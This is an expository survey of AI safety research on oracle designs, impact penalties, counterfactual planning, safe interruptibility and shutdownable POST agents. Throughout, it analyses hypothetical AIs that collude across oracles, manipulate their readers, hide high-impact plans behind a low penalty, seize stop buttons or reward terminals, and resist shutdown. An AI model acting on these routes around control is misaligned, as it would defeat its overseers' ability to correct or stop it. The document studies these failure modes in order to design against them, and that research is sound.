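Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, doesn't change the AI's motive. The oracle would still choose an answer that led to its escape if it could, but it has to pick from a short list that people have judged safe. In the most extreme version, it can only say yes or no. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) traces this restriction to the 2012 study of oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, which also suggested resetting the AI after each question so that it couldn't manipulate people over a long series of answers.

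For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The estimate will be rough, because the danger also depends on the question. For example, "yes" is a harmless answer when the question is whether it will rain, but a dangerous one when it is whether to connect the oracle to the internet.

The oracle gets its reward after people have read its answer and seen what happened. Suppose they ask which of n companies' shares will do best over the next week. If the company the oracle names comes in at rank r, the reward is (n − r) ÷ (n − 1). With five companies, naming the best earns 1, the third-best 0.5 and the worst 0.

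Since people always read the answer, it can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose the shares of three companies would rise by 5%, 4% and 3% if the oracle gave no answer. If naming a company attracts enough buyers to add half a percentage point, naming the second company raises its gain only to 4.5%, so the oracle does best by naming the first. But if naming a company adds three points, whichever company the oracle names will rise the most, so all three answers earn the full reward and the oracle decides the result instead of predicting it.

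Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle announces it. The share question has this property when an announcement adds half a point, but not when it adds three. For questions with this property, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one, and people don't have to throw any answers away.

The design can also handle questions with no obvious measure of success. If people want to know which research project to fund, they can fund the one the oracle names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They can judge this by personal impression, as long as the oracle can predict their impressions. But an oracle rewarded this way may favour projects that impress the judges over better ones.

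### Why two safe answers can be dangerous together

The low-bandwidth oracle's reward has to be episodic, like the counterfactual oracle's. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its escape. Using a different oracle for each question doesn't necessarily prevent this.

Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people trust any message of up to five bits, but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages that people have judged safe, but nobody has judged the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations.

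For example, suppose people use two oracles to choose which of 1,024 computer programs to run. The programs are arranged in a grid, and one oracle names the row while the other names the column. No row or column is dangerous on its own, but one square holds a program that would release both oracles. If people can't score the row until they have the column and have run the program, both oracles do best by pointing to that square.

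The solution is to check the first oracle's answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before asking the second one. It then has nothing to gain from a later release. This works only for questions that people can split into parts and check part by part, which probably excludes many of the questions they most want to ask. Designers of low-impact AIs face a similar problem when they combine several outputs.

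Refusing to answer also conveys information. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* points out that an untrusted system that can withhold answers has one bit of influence per question, and wonders whether it could conquer the world with a kilobyte or less. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which the system could convey in 800 searches of ten questions each. Nobody knows how many bits would be dangerous, but limiting each answer is of little use without also limiting the total.

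### Cooperation without communication

Checking answers one at a time stops an oracle from being rewarded later for its part in a plan, but it may not stop oracles from cooperating if each can predict how the others reason. Armstrong's one-bit method assumes that the designers have prevented this kind of cooperation, called acausal trade. Without that assumption, an AI might choose its bit to keep a bargain with another AI instead of to answer the question.

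*Acausal trade barriers* uses two AIs that can't communicate to illustrate the problem. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley values only staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. They reason in the same way, so each concludes that the other will make the same choice. Both therefore choose to make the other's item, since each then gets ten of what it values instead of one.

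Armstrong's remedy is to subtract from Clippy's utility the number of paperclips it would expect if a very unlikely failure had kept it from ever being switched on. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is running, so a helpful Stapley would make ten paperclips in either case. Cooperating is therefore worth 10 − 10 = 0 to Clippy. If each AI pursues only its own goal, Clippy makes one paperclip that wouldn't otherwise exist, worth 1 − 0 = 1. With the same change to Stapley's utility, both stop cooperating.

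A commenter worried that Clippy might replace other paperclip makers with its own subagents so that their output would count as Clippy's. This doesn't seem to work, because if the others would have made 100 paperclips without Clippy, the formula subtracts 100 whether or not Clippy replaces them.

The barrier has a more serious weakness when the other agent can check whether Clippy is running. Stapley could then make ten paperclips if Clippy is on and none if it is off. Nothing is subtracted, so helping is again worth 10 to Clippy and the bargain is possible again. Oracles could be in this position, because people keep records of their answers. An AI that escaped with the help of several oracles could use those records to work out which oracles had contributed, and reward any that were still running.

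## Getting useful results from a low-impact AI

An impact penalty is meant to cover all the ways an AI might affect the world, including those that remain when its answers are limited to a few bits. Arbital's *Low impact* explains the purpose with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted brooms multiply and keep pouring water into a full cauldron. An AI with an impact penalty would have a reason to fill the cauldron and leave everything else alone. But people want powerful AIs to change things, and a penalty strong enough to prevent a catastrophe might also prevent a cure for cancer. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to get a large benefit from an AI that avoids large effects.

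### Putting a number on impact

The AI maximises U = u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact, and μ sets the weight of the impact penalty. R compares the world with one where the AI never ran. Armstrong and Levinstein make that second world possible by sending the AI's starting signal through an unstable gas, which almost always lets it through (X) but has a tiny chance of blocking it (¬X). The AI runs in a closed room only so that people can't see whether it is on. If they could, they would react, and the two worlds would differ whatever the AI did.

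Everything the AI does moves some atoms, and those movements spread, so R has to leave out most differences. The main measure uses the list of billions of facts described earlier. Worlds that agree on every fact form a single cell, V, and R is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

If a cell has a probability of 0.30 with the AI off and 0.29 with it on, and no other cell's probability changes by more, then R is 0.01.

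The AI makes both forecasts itself, so nobody has to measure the facts. It has to make them separately before subtracting, for a reason Armstrong explains in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Switching on an AI might cause a hurricane to strike a different place, as almost any small event could. If the AI can't tell where, its forecast for each town is the same whether or not it is switched on, and R stays low. An AI that estimated the difference directly would report a large impact, because it would be nearly sure that some town's weather had changed.

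The formula can miss a large change, though. Suppose 1,000 cells are equally likely without the AI, and the AI takes over and makes 1,000 different cells equally likely instead. No cell's probability has changed by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001. Adding up the changes over all the cells would give 2, the highest possible total. The earlier post considers a sum like this, but with billions of facts, many trivial changes might also add up to a large total. Neither version meets Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that the penalty have no upper limit.

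They also suggest taking a large set of utility functions, chosen to include whatever people might care about, and defining R as the largest difference X makes to the expected value of any of them. Another measure is how much randomly sampled data about the world 50 years later a much better reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. The less data it would need, the larger the impact. A third measure compares only the spread of possible futures, since a world run by a powerful AI would probably be more predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI might produce a similar spread over very different worlds, as in the example with 1,000 cells.

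A commenter on *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong's post about the 50-year test, suggested that an AI could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last year hiding the evidence. Armstrong answered that the AI would have to recreate 49 years of art and engineering, make new people with false memories, and catch up with light that had already left the area. He also liked the idea of testing at more than one date. The test makes cheating very hard, but it depends on the AI's own estimate of what a better reasoner would find.

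### Turning down the penalty

The obvious way to get work out of the AI is to start with μ so high that it does nothing, then lower μ until it does something useful. Suppose the AI's task is to make 1,000 paperclips, and u rises from 0 to 1 as the number of paperclips approaches 1,000. The AI can run the factory normally, with a small risk of breakdowns, or take over the world first to make sure nothing goes wrong.

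| Action | u | R | U if μ = 0.01 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the factory | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.9799 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Take over first | 1 | 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.1 | −89 |

The AI runs the factory normally at any μ between about 0.02 and 98, so people who lowered μ slowly from 100 would find a safe value. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range could be much narrower. People might lower μ a million times without any effect, then jump past the safe range on the next step.

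There may be no range of μ in which the AI is both useful and safe. If people hear that an AI has done something useful, the news might affect economic policy and the future of AI research. Suppose this raises R for running the factory to 0.9. Running it is then worth 0.98 − 0.9μ and taking over is worth 1 − 0.9μ, so taking over is worth more whatever μ is. The AI takes over if μ is below about 1.1 and otherwise does nothing.

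Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that people might not notice when they had left the safe range, because the AI could foresee long-term effects that they couldn't.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically while the agent works. Their method raises it after a harmful action and lowers it a little after a harmless one, and they prove that this keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. This is useful for small, frequent harms that people can see, but not for preventing a takeover, where even one occurrence is too many.

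### Exempting the answer

Armstrong and Levinstein think it is easier to describe the benefit people want than all the harms they don't want. They therefore suggest exempting the benefit from the penalty.

*Reduced impact AI* imagines a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it. People need an AI to tell them where to aim. Saving the planet is an enormous impact, so an ordinary penalty would stop the AI from helping. The designers therefore add the AI's message, O, to both sides of the comparison:

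R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|.

The AI now compares a world where it sent the coordinates with a world where it was off and the same coordinates came out anyway. To make the second world possible, the designers connect the output wire to a noisy gas that produces random messages when the AI is off. The gas would almost never produce the right coordinates, but the comparison only includes cases where it does. The comet is gone in both worlds, so saving the Earth adds nothing to R. If the AI also copied itself onto other computers, that would still add to R.

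The designers have to specify that the message came from the gas. Otherwise, anyone who saw a sensible message from an AI that was supposedly off would conclude that something else had switched it on, and the comparison would no longer be with a world without the AI.

People treat the coordinates like any other advice and use them to aim the laser. The AI ignores everything that happens because of its message, including any harm, so the penalty doesn't make the message safe. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an unsafe output channel. This setup closes off the AI's other routes to influence, but people still have to guard against a harmful answer in some other way, such as by accepting only coordinates. *Reduced impact AI* also suggests a smaller penalty for effects that go through the channel, instead of none. A commenter warned that people might have trouble choosing the range of permitted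 answers, because too narrow a range could make the answer useless and too wide a range could let the AI do whatever it wanted.

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to exempt a successful result instead of a message. Suppose people want to know which of 1,000 stocks to buy. If the AI is off, a random process picks one, so a recommendation doesn't prove the AI is on. If the stock outperforms all the others, people announce that the advice was good. The AI has to keep its impact low given that announcement, so it compares a world where its advice succeeded with one where a random pick did.

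A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best, so a world with a lucky pick isn't very strange. The AI makes that world much more likely, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump". If the AI made its stock succeed by taking over the exchange, the world would look very different from one with a lucky pick, and R would be high.

Making the announcement the AI's goal would be dangerous, because the AI could force people to make it. Using it as a condition is safer, because in a world without the AI, people would make the announcement only if the stock really had done well. But the penalty as described covers only worlds with the announcement. An AI whose pick failed could do anything without adding to R, so the designers would need a second comparison for failures.

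### Half an answer each

Another proposal, from Armstrong's *high impact from low impact*, doesn't exempt anything. It replaces the comet with an asteroid and splits the coordinates between two AIs, which Armstrong and Levinstein call Alice and Bob. Alice has to give the correct x-coordinate and Bob the correct y-coordinate.

Each AI has a small chance of never starting. Alice is indifferent to what happens in worlds where Bob is on, and has to keep its impact low in worlds where Bob is off. Bob has the same instructions about Alice. This is effective disbelief, so Alice acts as if Bob were off even if Alice is almost certain that Bob is on. If Bob were off, there would be no correct y-coordinate and the laser would miss, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate without having much impact. Bob gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. People feed both coordinates into the laser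 and destroy the asteroid.

One commenter pointed out that the y-coordinate might be right anyway, and asked why Alice needed to know about Bob at all. Suppose each coordinate has 1,000 possible values and only one pair hits the asteroid. If Bob is off and the y-coordinate is random, a correct x-coordinate raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand, so R is about 0.001. With μ = 100 and a correct coordinate worth 1, giving it is worth about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to Alice, so she would give it. If Alice accounted for Bob's help, the correct x-coordinate would almost certainly save the Earth. R would then be close to 1 and giving the coordinate would be worth about −99, so she would refuse.

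Another commenter asked why people would need two AIs if they could already make one act on a false belief. Armstrong answered that deflecting the asteroid "without having undue impact on the world" is hard to define. To him, low impact seemed easier to define and a false belief much easier, so he hoped to combine the two and get that outcome without having to define it.

Using two AIs relies on the coordinates having far more impact together than separately, which is the same effect that made the two five-bit answers dangerous. The penalty therefore never covers the complete answer. If the correct pair of coordinates also sent debris towards a city, neither AI's penalty would include the damage.

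Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), thought that even one coordinate could be dangerous if the AI had to work out the physics itself, because the "correct" number might affect the world in unintended ways. If people had a complete mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could just use an oracle that solves maths problems. Someone replied that the asteroid was only meant to illustrate how two AIs could keep their impact low without coordinating. That is reasonable, but Kosoy's objection still applies to any real use of the method.

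### Acting as if the asteroid will hit

Alice's false assumption that Bob is off can also affect the rest of its plans. If Bob is off, the asteroid will almost certainly hit, so Alice has little reason to consider what would happen after that. One commenter imagined an AI that starts a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers and, to keep its impact low, recruits only people who won't want their money back before the asteroid arrives. If the laser then stops the asteroid, those investors will eventually want their money back.

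In *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong describes what he calls a critical flaw. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Bob is almost certainly on, but Alice doesn't count what happens in that case, so the robot could do anything. Armstrong's tentative solution is to give Alice the further goal that a hypothetical superintelligent observer studying Alice's output shouldn't be able to tell that Bob's status had anything to do with it. If the robot is safe when Bob is off, and nothing in its program depends on Bob, it is probably also safe when Bob is on.

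Armstrong and Levinstein face a similar problem in letting the AIs move around. A robot that saw the other one working would need increasingly complicated explanations to keep acting as if the other were off, and its behaviour would become undefined. They consider having each AI learn general rules, such as not taking over the world, and build a helper that follows those rules whether or not the other AI is on. But a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on, also counts as low impact when the other AI is off. People can see that this rule is artificial, but nobody has found an easy way to exclude all such rules.

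AIs answering separate parts of a question might also collude to produce the same answer as a single AI, according to a commenter on *Reduced impact AI*. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but they call this a patch. They point out that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more problems, which may happen before the idea is safe.

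In the paper, Bob isn't running in the worlds that Alice counts, so it can't do anything for Alice there. In the original post, Bob is running in those worlds and only its signal is scrambled, so the two could still have something to trade if Bob had some other way to affect the world.

### Forecasting without the penalty

An AI with an impact penalty has a reason to look for plans that have large effects but a low R. In *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong wonders whether indifference could prevent this. The AI would calculate its impact as if it had no penalty. It would then have no need to disguise its plans, so a dangerous AI would predict a large impact and get a large penalty.

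For example, suppose that without a penalty, an AI would take over a town, an action with an R of 0.9. With the penalty, it finds a way to do nearly the same thing with a measured R of only 0.01. Armstrong's proposal would penalize it for an R of 0.9.

He presents this as an unformed idea, and it has an obvious gap. If the 0.9 depends only on the AI's goal, it is subtracted equally from every plan and doesn't change which one is best. The idea works better for choosing between AIs. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a "master" AI writes the program for a "disciple" that does the work. The master could judge each possible disciple by what that disciple would do without a penalty, and would then have a reason to write one that was harmless even without the penalty.

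A commenter thought the AI could get around the restriction. It couldn't take its own penalty into account, but it could predict how a similar AI that did would behave, and realise how useful that behaviour would be. An AI that couldn't make such predictions might be badly crippled. This objection seems right, because ignoring a measurement in a detonator removes very little of what an AI knows, while here the AI would have to ignore a fact about how agents like itself behave.

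### Reading the answer an hour later

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* feared that an impact penalty would make an AI more active. Any small action changes the world through the butterfly effect, so the AI might deploy nanotechnology everywhere to push the world back to where it would have been. For example, if an oracle's answer made someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevented a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, the oracle might break out of its box and destroy Florida as the hurricane would have.

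The reply was that the AI can always do nothing. If u is between 0 and 1, the AI won't choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1, so it won't use the nanotechnology if doing so has a higher expected penalty than that. The AI also counts only effects it can predict, and it can't predict which sneeze will prevent a hurricane. But this reply doesn't cover an AI that can predict a large effect. Such an AI might know that its answer to a maths question will lead to a new source of energy, and that refusing to answer would also change what people do next.

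The delayed-reading proposal gets around this by limiting the time in which impact counts:

1. People put the AI in a well-insulated box and give it a question. Its penalty covers only effects outside the box during the next hour.
2. The AI writes its answer in a small part of the computer's memory.
3. After 30 minutes, people destroy everything in the box except the answer.
4. After the hour is up, they take out the answer and read it.

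The AI ignores the answer's effects because they come too late to count, not because it expects nobody to read the answer. The penalty still applies if it breaks out during the hour. Without that penalty, an AI whose goal is to control some signal of success might escape and kill everyone who could interfere.

A sceptic in the discussion asked whether a low-impact AI was any better than an AI that cares only about the next hour, can output only a few bits, and gets blown up afterwards. The penalty adds some protection, because such an AI could still do a lot of damage within the hour. But the AI might send out machines that wait an hour before doing anything. The proposal's defender thought this would be hard without any predictable effect outside the box, provided people destroyed the box's contents thoroughly.

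The defender was much less confident about the answer itself, and doubted that people could stop an AI from choosing it maliciously. If the task's utility u still depends on what happens the following year, the AI has a reason to write an answer that manipulates its readers, and the penalty R won't count the effects of that manipulation. So the task has to end within the hour too, which makes the design much like an episodic oracle.

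### What counts as a change

Whether the penalty prevents a disaster depends on how the designers describe the world. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will move the planets far from their usual orbits over a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone has a trivial impact by comparison. People would consider killing everyone the greater impact because they care more about human lives than about orbits.

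In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Victoria Krakovna said an impact measure probably can't be useful without building in something about what people value. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water. Whether spilling it matters depends on what people want the water for.

This weakens one of the approach's main attractions, that designers wouldn't have to define human values. Naiff and Goel argue that defining impact is still easier than teaching an AI everything people value. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it has a large impact, and designers could count a change as large if anyone considered it large. If designers overestimate impact, the AI only becomes somewhat less useful. These are good reasons to think impact is easier to define, but counting a change as large whenever anyone considers it large could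 rule out a great deal of useful work.

The choice of comparison also causes problems. If an AI compares the present with a world where it never ran, it has a reason to undo its own good work. After curing a patient, for instance, it could lower its impact by letting her die at the point when she would have died without the cure. Naiff and Goel consider comparing each action with doing nothing from then on, but a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses these comparisons to measure change, not to judge how well an agent performs, so a penalty based on them treats improvements the same way as damage.

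The AI also calculates R with its own model of the world, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what happens if it changes that model. They argue that an AI committed to low impact should make sure its future versions are too, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel see a direct incentive for the AI to alter its model so that it believes its impact is low, and they found little research on the problem.

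### Impact penalties in recent work

Later researchers have mostly used other measures, such as attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can get around limits on its own power by building another agent, because the measure covers only what the first agent can do. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts avoids this loophole, since a change to a listed fact, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, counts whichever agent causes it.

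*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) finds that the existing measures work only in fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require observing the state of the world. A list of billions of facts doesn't have to be observed, but an AI would need to forecast extraordinarily well to use it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe everything. It ranks low impact above the agent's task, so no success at the task can make up for a violation. This avoids trading impact off against the task, but makes a mistake in the impact measure more serious.

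Researchers have mostly tested agents built on language models for side effects instead of penalising them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) does try a penalty, in experiments where agents could do each other favours, some of which risked harming a team that wasn't present. When harm to the absent team was penalised, the share of these risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of requests that the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

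Harm fell by almost half and help by about a tenth, which is a fairly good exchange. But the researchers knew which harm to penalise, while Armstrong and Levinstein want a penalty that also works for harms nobody has thought of. In the same experiments, the researchers also gave agents automatic feedback identifying which piece of code had caused a failure. The results suggest that this can help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do them.

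## Building indifference into planners and trained agents

Most versions of indifference require someone to write a correction, a fixed reward or a penalty into the AI's goals. Critics of the 2010 method pointed out that a real system may have no utility function to edit. Researchers have since tried to get the same property by editing the model of the world an agent plans with, or by training an agent to behave as if it were indifferent.

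### Planning in an edited world

The oracle that plans for a blank screen is an example of a general method Holtman calls counterfactual planning. The agent plans in a copy of its world model that leaves out the influence of whatever the designers want it to ignore, then carries out the first step of the plan in the real world.

For a stop button, the designers edit the copy so that people can still press the button, but the agent carries on working afterwards. Suppose a robot makes 10 paperclips an hour during a ten-hour shift, and there is a 90% chance that someone will press the button after the first hour. The robot could spend that hour disabling the button instead of working. In an accurate model, leaving the button alone is worth 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19 paperclips and disabling it is worth 90. In the edited copy, leaving it alone is worth 10 + 90 = 100 and disabling it is still worth 90,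 so the robot leaves the button alone and works. If someone does press the button, a separate rule overrides the plan and makes the robot do nothing from then on.

Holtman attaches two more safeguards to the same rule. One stops the agent after a fixed time, in case the people in charge can no longer press the button. The other stops the agent if the utility it expects from its plan rises above a set limit, which could mean that it is gaining power faster than people can supervise it. Neither safeguard exists in the planning copy, so the agent has no direct reason to interfere with them.

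Holtman argues that an agent, however clever, would gain no reward by removing its safeguards, because its reward function applies only to the edited copy it uses for planning, where the safeguards do not reduce its reward. This argument holds as long as all of the agent's planning takes place in that copy.

### Moving the arrows

Holtman draws these models as diagrams. One shows an agent with an input terminal, where people can replace its reward function if they find a mistake in it. For each moment, the diagram has one node each for the terminal's signal, the rest of the world, the agent's action and the agent's reward. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second.

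In an accurate diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the next signal to the reward, because the action can influence the signal and the agent scores itself by whatever reward function the terminal is sending. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 whatever the agent does. The agent enters the new function, because doing so brings no reward now but an enormous one a moment later. It would fight people for the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

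Holtman edits the diagram so that the arrows to later rewards all start at the current signal instead of at later signals. In the edited diagram, the agent's action can still change the later signals, but those signals don't affect any reward. Entering the new function now brings no reward at first and no extra reward afterwards, so the agent makes the 10 paperclips.

The agent can still change its goal. At the next moment, it reads the terminal again and makes a new planning copy that starts from the signal there. If people have entered a better reward function, the agent switches to it. Like an agent with a corrective reward, it pursues its old goal until the change and its new goal afterwards. Holtman had already built an agent with exactly the same behaviour by adding a balancing term to its reward, as Armstrong does. However, he needed some dense proofs to establish properties that are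 easy to see in the diagram.

The diagrams also give a general definition of indifference. An agent is indifferent to a node if changing the node's value in any way would leave the planning copy's expected utility the same. This is guaranteed if no path runs from an action through the node to a reward. Deleting every reward would always achieve this, but the agent would then do nothing useful, so designers have to choose carefully which arrows to cut.

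Some of the gaps in Armstrong's correction reappear here. The agent ignores the terminal's signal but not the metal in the terminal, which it could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap metal closer. The agent might also find that threatening people gets it more paperclips, and that threats work better if it blocks the stop button first. This would give it an indirect reason to seize the button, even in the edited copy. The people in the copy have a terminal that doesn't work, so the agent may expect an attack from them and prepare for a fight that the real people have no reason to start.

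Counterfactual planning has one clear advantage over the 2010 correction: nobody has to calculate average utilities for each history. But the agent must have a separate world model in which designers can recognise the part that represents the button or the signal. A neural network trained to map observations directly to actions has no such model.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. If people often interrupt a robot in one corridor, it might learn to avoid that corridor even if it has no concept of an interruption. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely interruptible agents*.

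In their setup, an interruption replaces the agent's action with one that people choose. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition, under which learning is safely interruptible if the agent, despite the interruptions, still learns a policy that would earn the most reward without further interruptions. Interruptions can't take effect every time, because the agent would never learn what its own choices are worth, but the chance that one takes effect should rise towards 1 over time.

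Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for going through the corridor, 2 for turning back halfway, and 8 for taking a longer route. Half the time, people make it turn back in the corridor. Q-learning, a learning rule, values each position by the best action available there, even if the robot took a different one. It values the corridor at 10, so the robot keeps going that way. Sarsa, another learning rule, values each position by the action the robot took there. It values the corridor at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the robot learns to take the longer route. Policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when high rewards follow it, have the same problem as Sarsa.

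Q-learning thus produces a kind of effective disbelief, since it values the corridor as if nobody would interrupt the robot there. This works only if the robot explores enough to learn what going through is worth. A simple modification can sometimes fix the other learning rules. Here, Sarsa could update its values using the action the robot had chosen before people overrode it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a test. An agent moves around a small grid where an interruption can hold it in place unless it presses a button. The desired agent is indifferent to interruptions and therefore leaves the button alone.

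The result for Q-learning depends on people overriding the agent's action. If they hold the robot in place instead, getting stuck is a property of the corridor, and the robot can't avoid the loss by choosing the best action once it is there. If the robot gets stuck half the time and earns 0, and otherwise earns 10, the corridor is worth 5 on average. If pressing the button first takes 2 off the reward but guarantees a clear run, pressing it is worth 8, so a Q-learning robot will learn to press it. Developers also mostly use policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so the Q-learning result offers those models little protection.

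### Preferences only between lives of the same length

A more recent proposal, Thornley's (2025) *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, aims to train the lack of preference directly. It suggests giving agents preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, lasting until someone shuts it down. A POST agent that likes paperclips prefers an hour-long life with three paperclips to an hour-long life with two. But it has no preference between a one-hour life and a two-hour life, no matter how many paperclips each contains.

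Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

An ordinary utility function can't represent these preferences, because they are incomplete. Thornley compares them to those of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. A utility function would have to give pistachio the same number as both kinds of mint, so it couldn't rank one mint above the other.

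This incompleteness makes the proposal promising. In the shutdown-button model of Soares and colleagues, the agent left the button alone only if the reward for shutting down was within a narrow range. If an agent with ordinary utilities is indifferent between a shorter and a longer life, any improvement to the longer one makes the agent prefer it and gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. A POST agent still has no preference between the two, however large the improvement.

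One worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences could make a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for free, and might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley answers that the agent could avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Why a POST agent wouldn't resist

Thornley argues that although a POST agent chooses at random between lives of different lengths, this doesn't mean it would choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. His reason is that a competent agent is never certain how long its life will be, and gives every length some probability whatever it does. So in practice it chooses between gambles that have the same possible lengths but different odds.

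In his main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can make one paperclip now or use the time to resist shutdown.

| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A POST agent allows shutdown, and the proof has three steps:

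1. The agent has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. With some mild further conditions, this also holds for gambles between different lives of each length.
2. An agent with no preference between several results won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally has no reason to bribe the person spinning it.
3. Resisting makes a late shutdown more likely, but it costs a paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. The agent therefore always chooses to allow shutdown.

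The same argument works whenever resisting shutdown makes the agent worse off for at least one length of life and better off for none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. An exception is an agent that builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site. It would block the button by accident, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down.

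Another exception arises if the agent treats surviving as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects 10 paperclips after resisting successfully, because success would mean it is very capable. Allowing shutdown is then better if shutdown comes early but worse if it comes late, so the proof doesn't apply. Thornley replies that surviving with hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only weakly. This reply depends on how the agent interprets its own success.

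### Ignoring the odds of shutdown

The agent also needs a way to choose when one option is better if it is shut down early and another is better if it is shut down late. Suppose it can either earn its user $1 now, or invest the time and earn $3 if shutdown comes late but nothing if it comes early.

Thornley proves that, given a few more conditions, the agent adds up the utilities for the different lengths and ignores their probabilities. Investing gives 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

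Suppose that designers have trained the agent to count a dollar equally in short and long lives. The proof compares investing and taking the dollar with an imaginary gamble, which has an even chance of a short or long life and gives 0 in a short life and 2.5 in a long one. Investing is better than this gamble because it gives as much in a short life and more in a long one. The agent doesn't mind moving 1.25 of the gamble's utility from the long life to the short one, which makes it 1.25 in both. This is better than taking the dollar, which gives 1 in both, so investing must be better than taking the dollar.

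Designers can also train the agent to weigh the lengths unequally. If a dollar counts nine times as much in a short life as in a long one, taking the dollar scores 9 × 1 + 1 = 10 and investing scores 3, so the agent takes the dollar. It acts as if there were a 90% chance of early shutdown, and as if nothing it did could change that.

Under both POST and Armstrong's correction, the agent has accurate beliefs and gains nothing by changing the odds of shutdown. The main difference is that a POST agent gives some weight to each possible trajectory length, much like the causally indifferent agent that prepared for a reactor shutdown. Armstrong's agent and Holtman's planner act as if shutdown will never happen, so they would invest even if they were almost certain to be shut down before the investment paid off.

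Another advantage Thornley mentions is that the proposal includes a training method, whereas Armstrong and Holtman specify what the agent should maximise but not how to train it to do so. This is probably the more important difference for today's systems.

### What a POST agent would still do

Ignoring the odds of shutdown can make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 either way. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. But the agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about stealing. That is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, though it doesn't undo harm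 the agent has already done.

A POST agent can also manage the news, like the agent that built a mechanical arm to press its own button. Suppose an agent is guaranteed $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. On heads, it earns nothing more and is shut down late. On tails, it has an 80% chance of being shut down early and a 20% chance of surviving to earn another $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that resists shutdown only on tails, which raises its chance of surviving tails to 80%.

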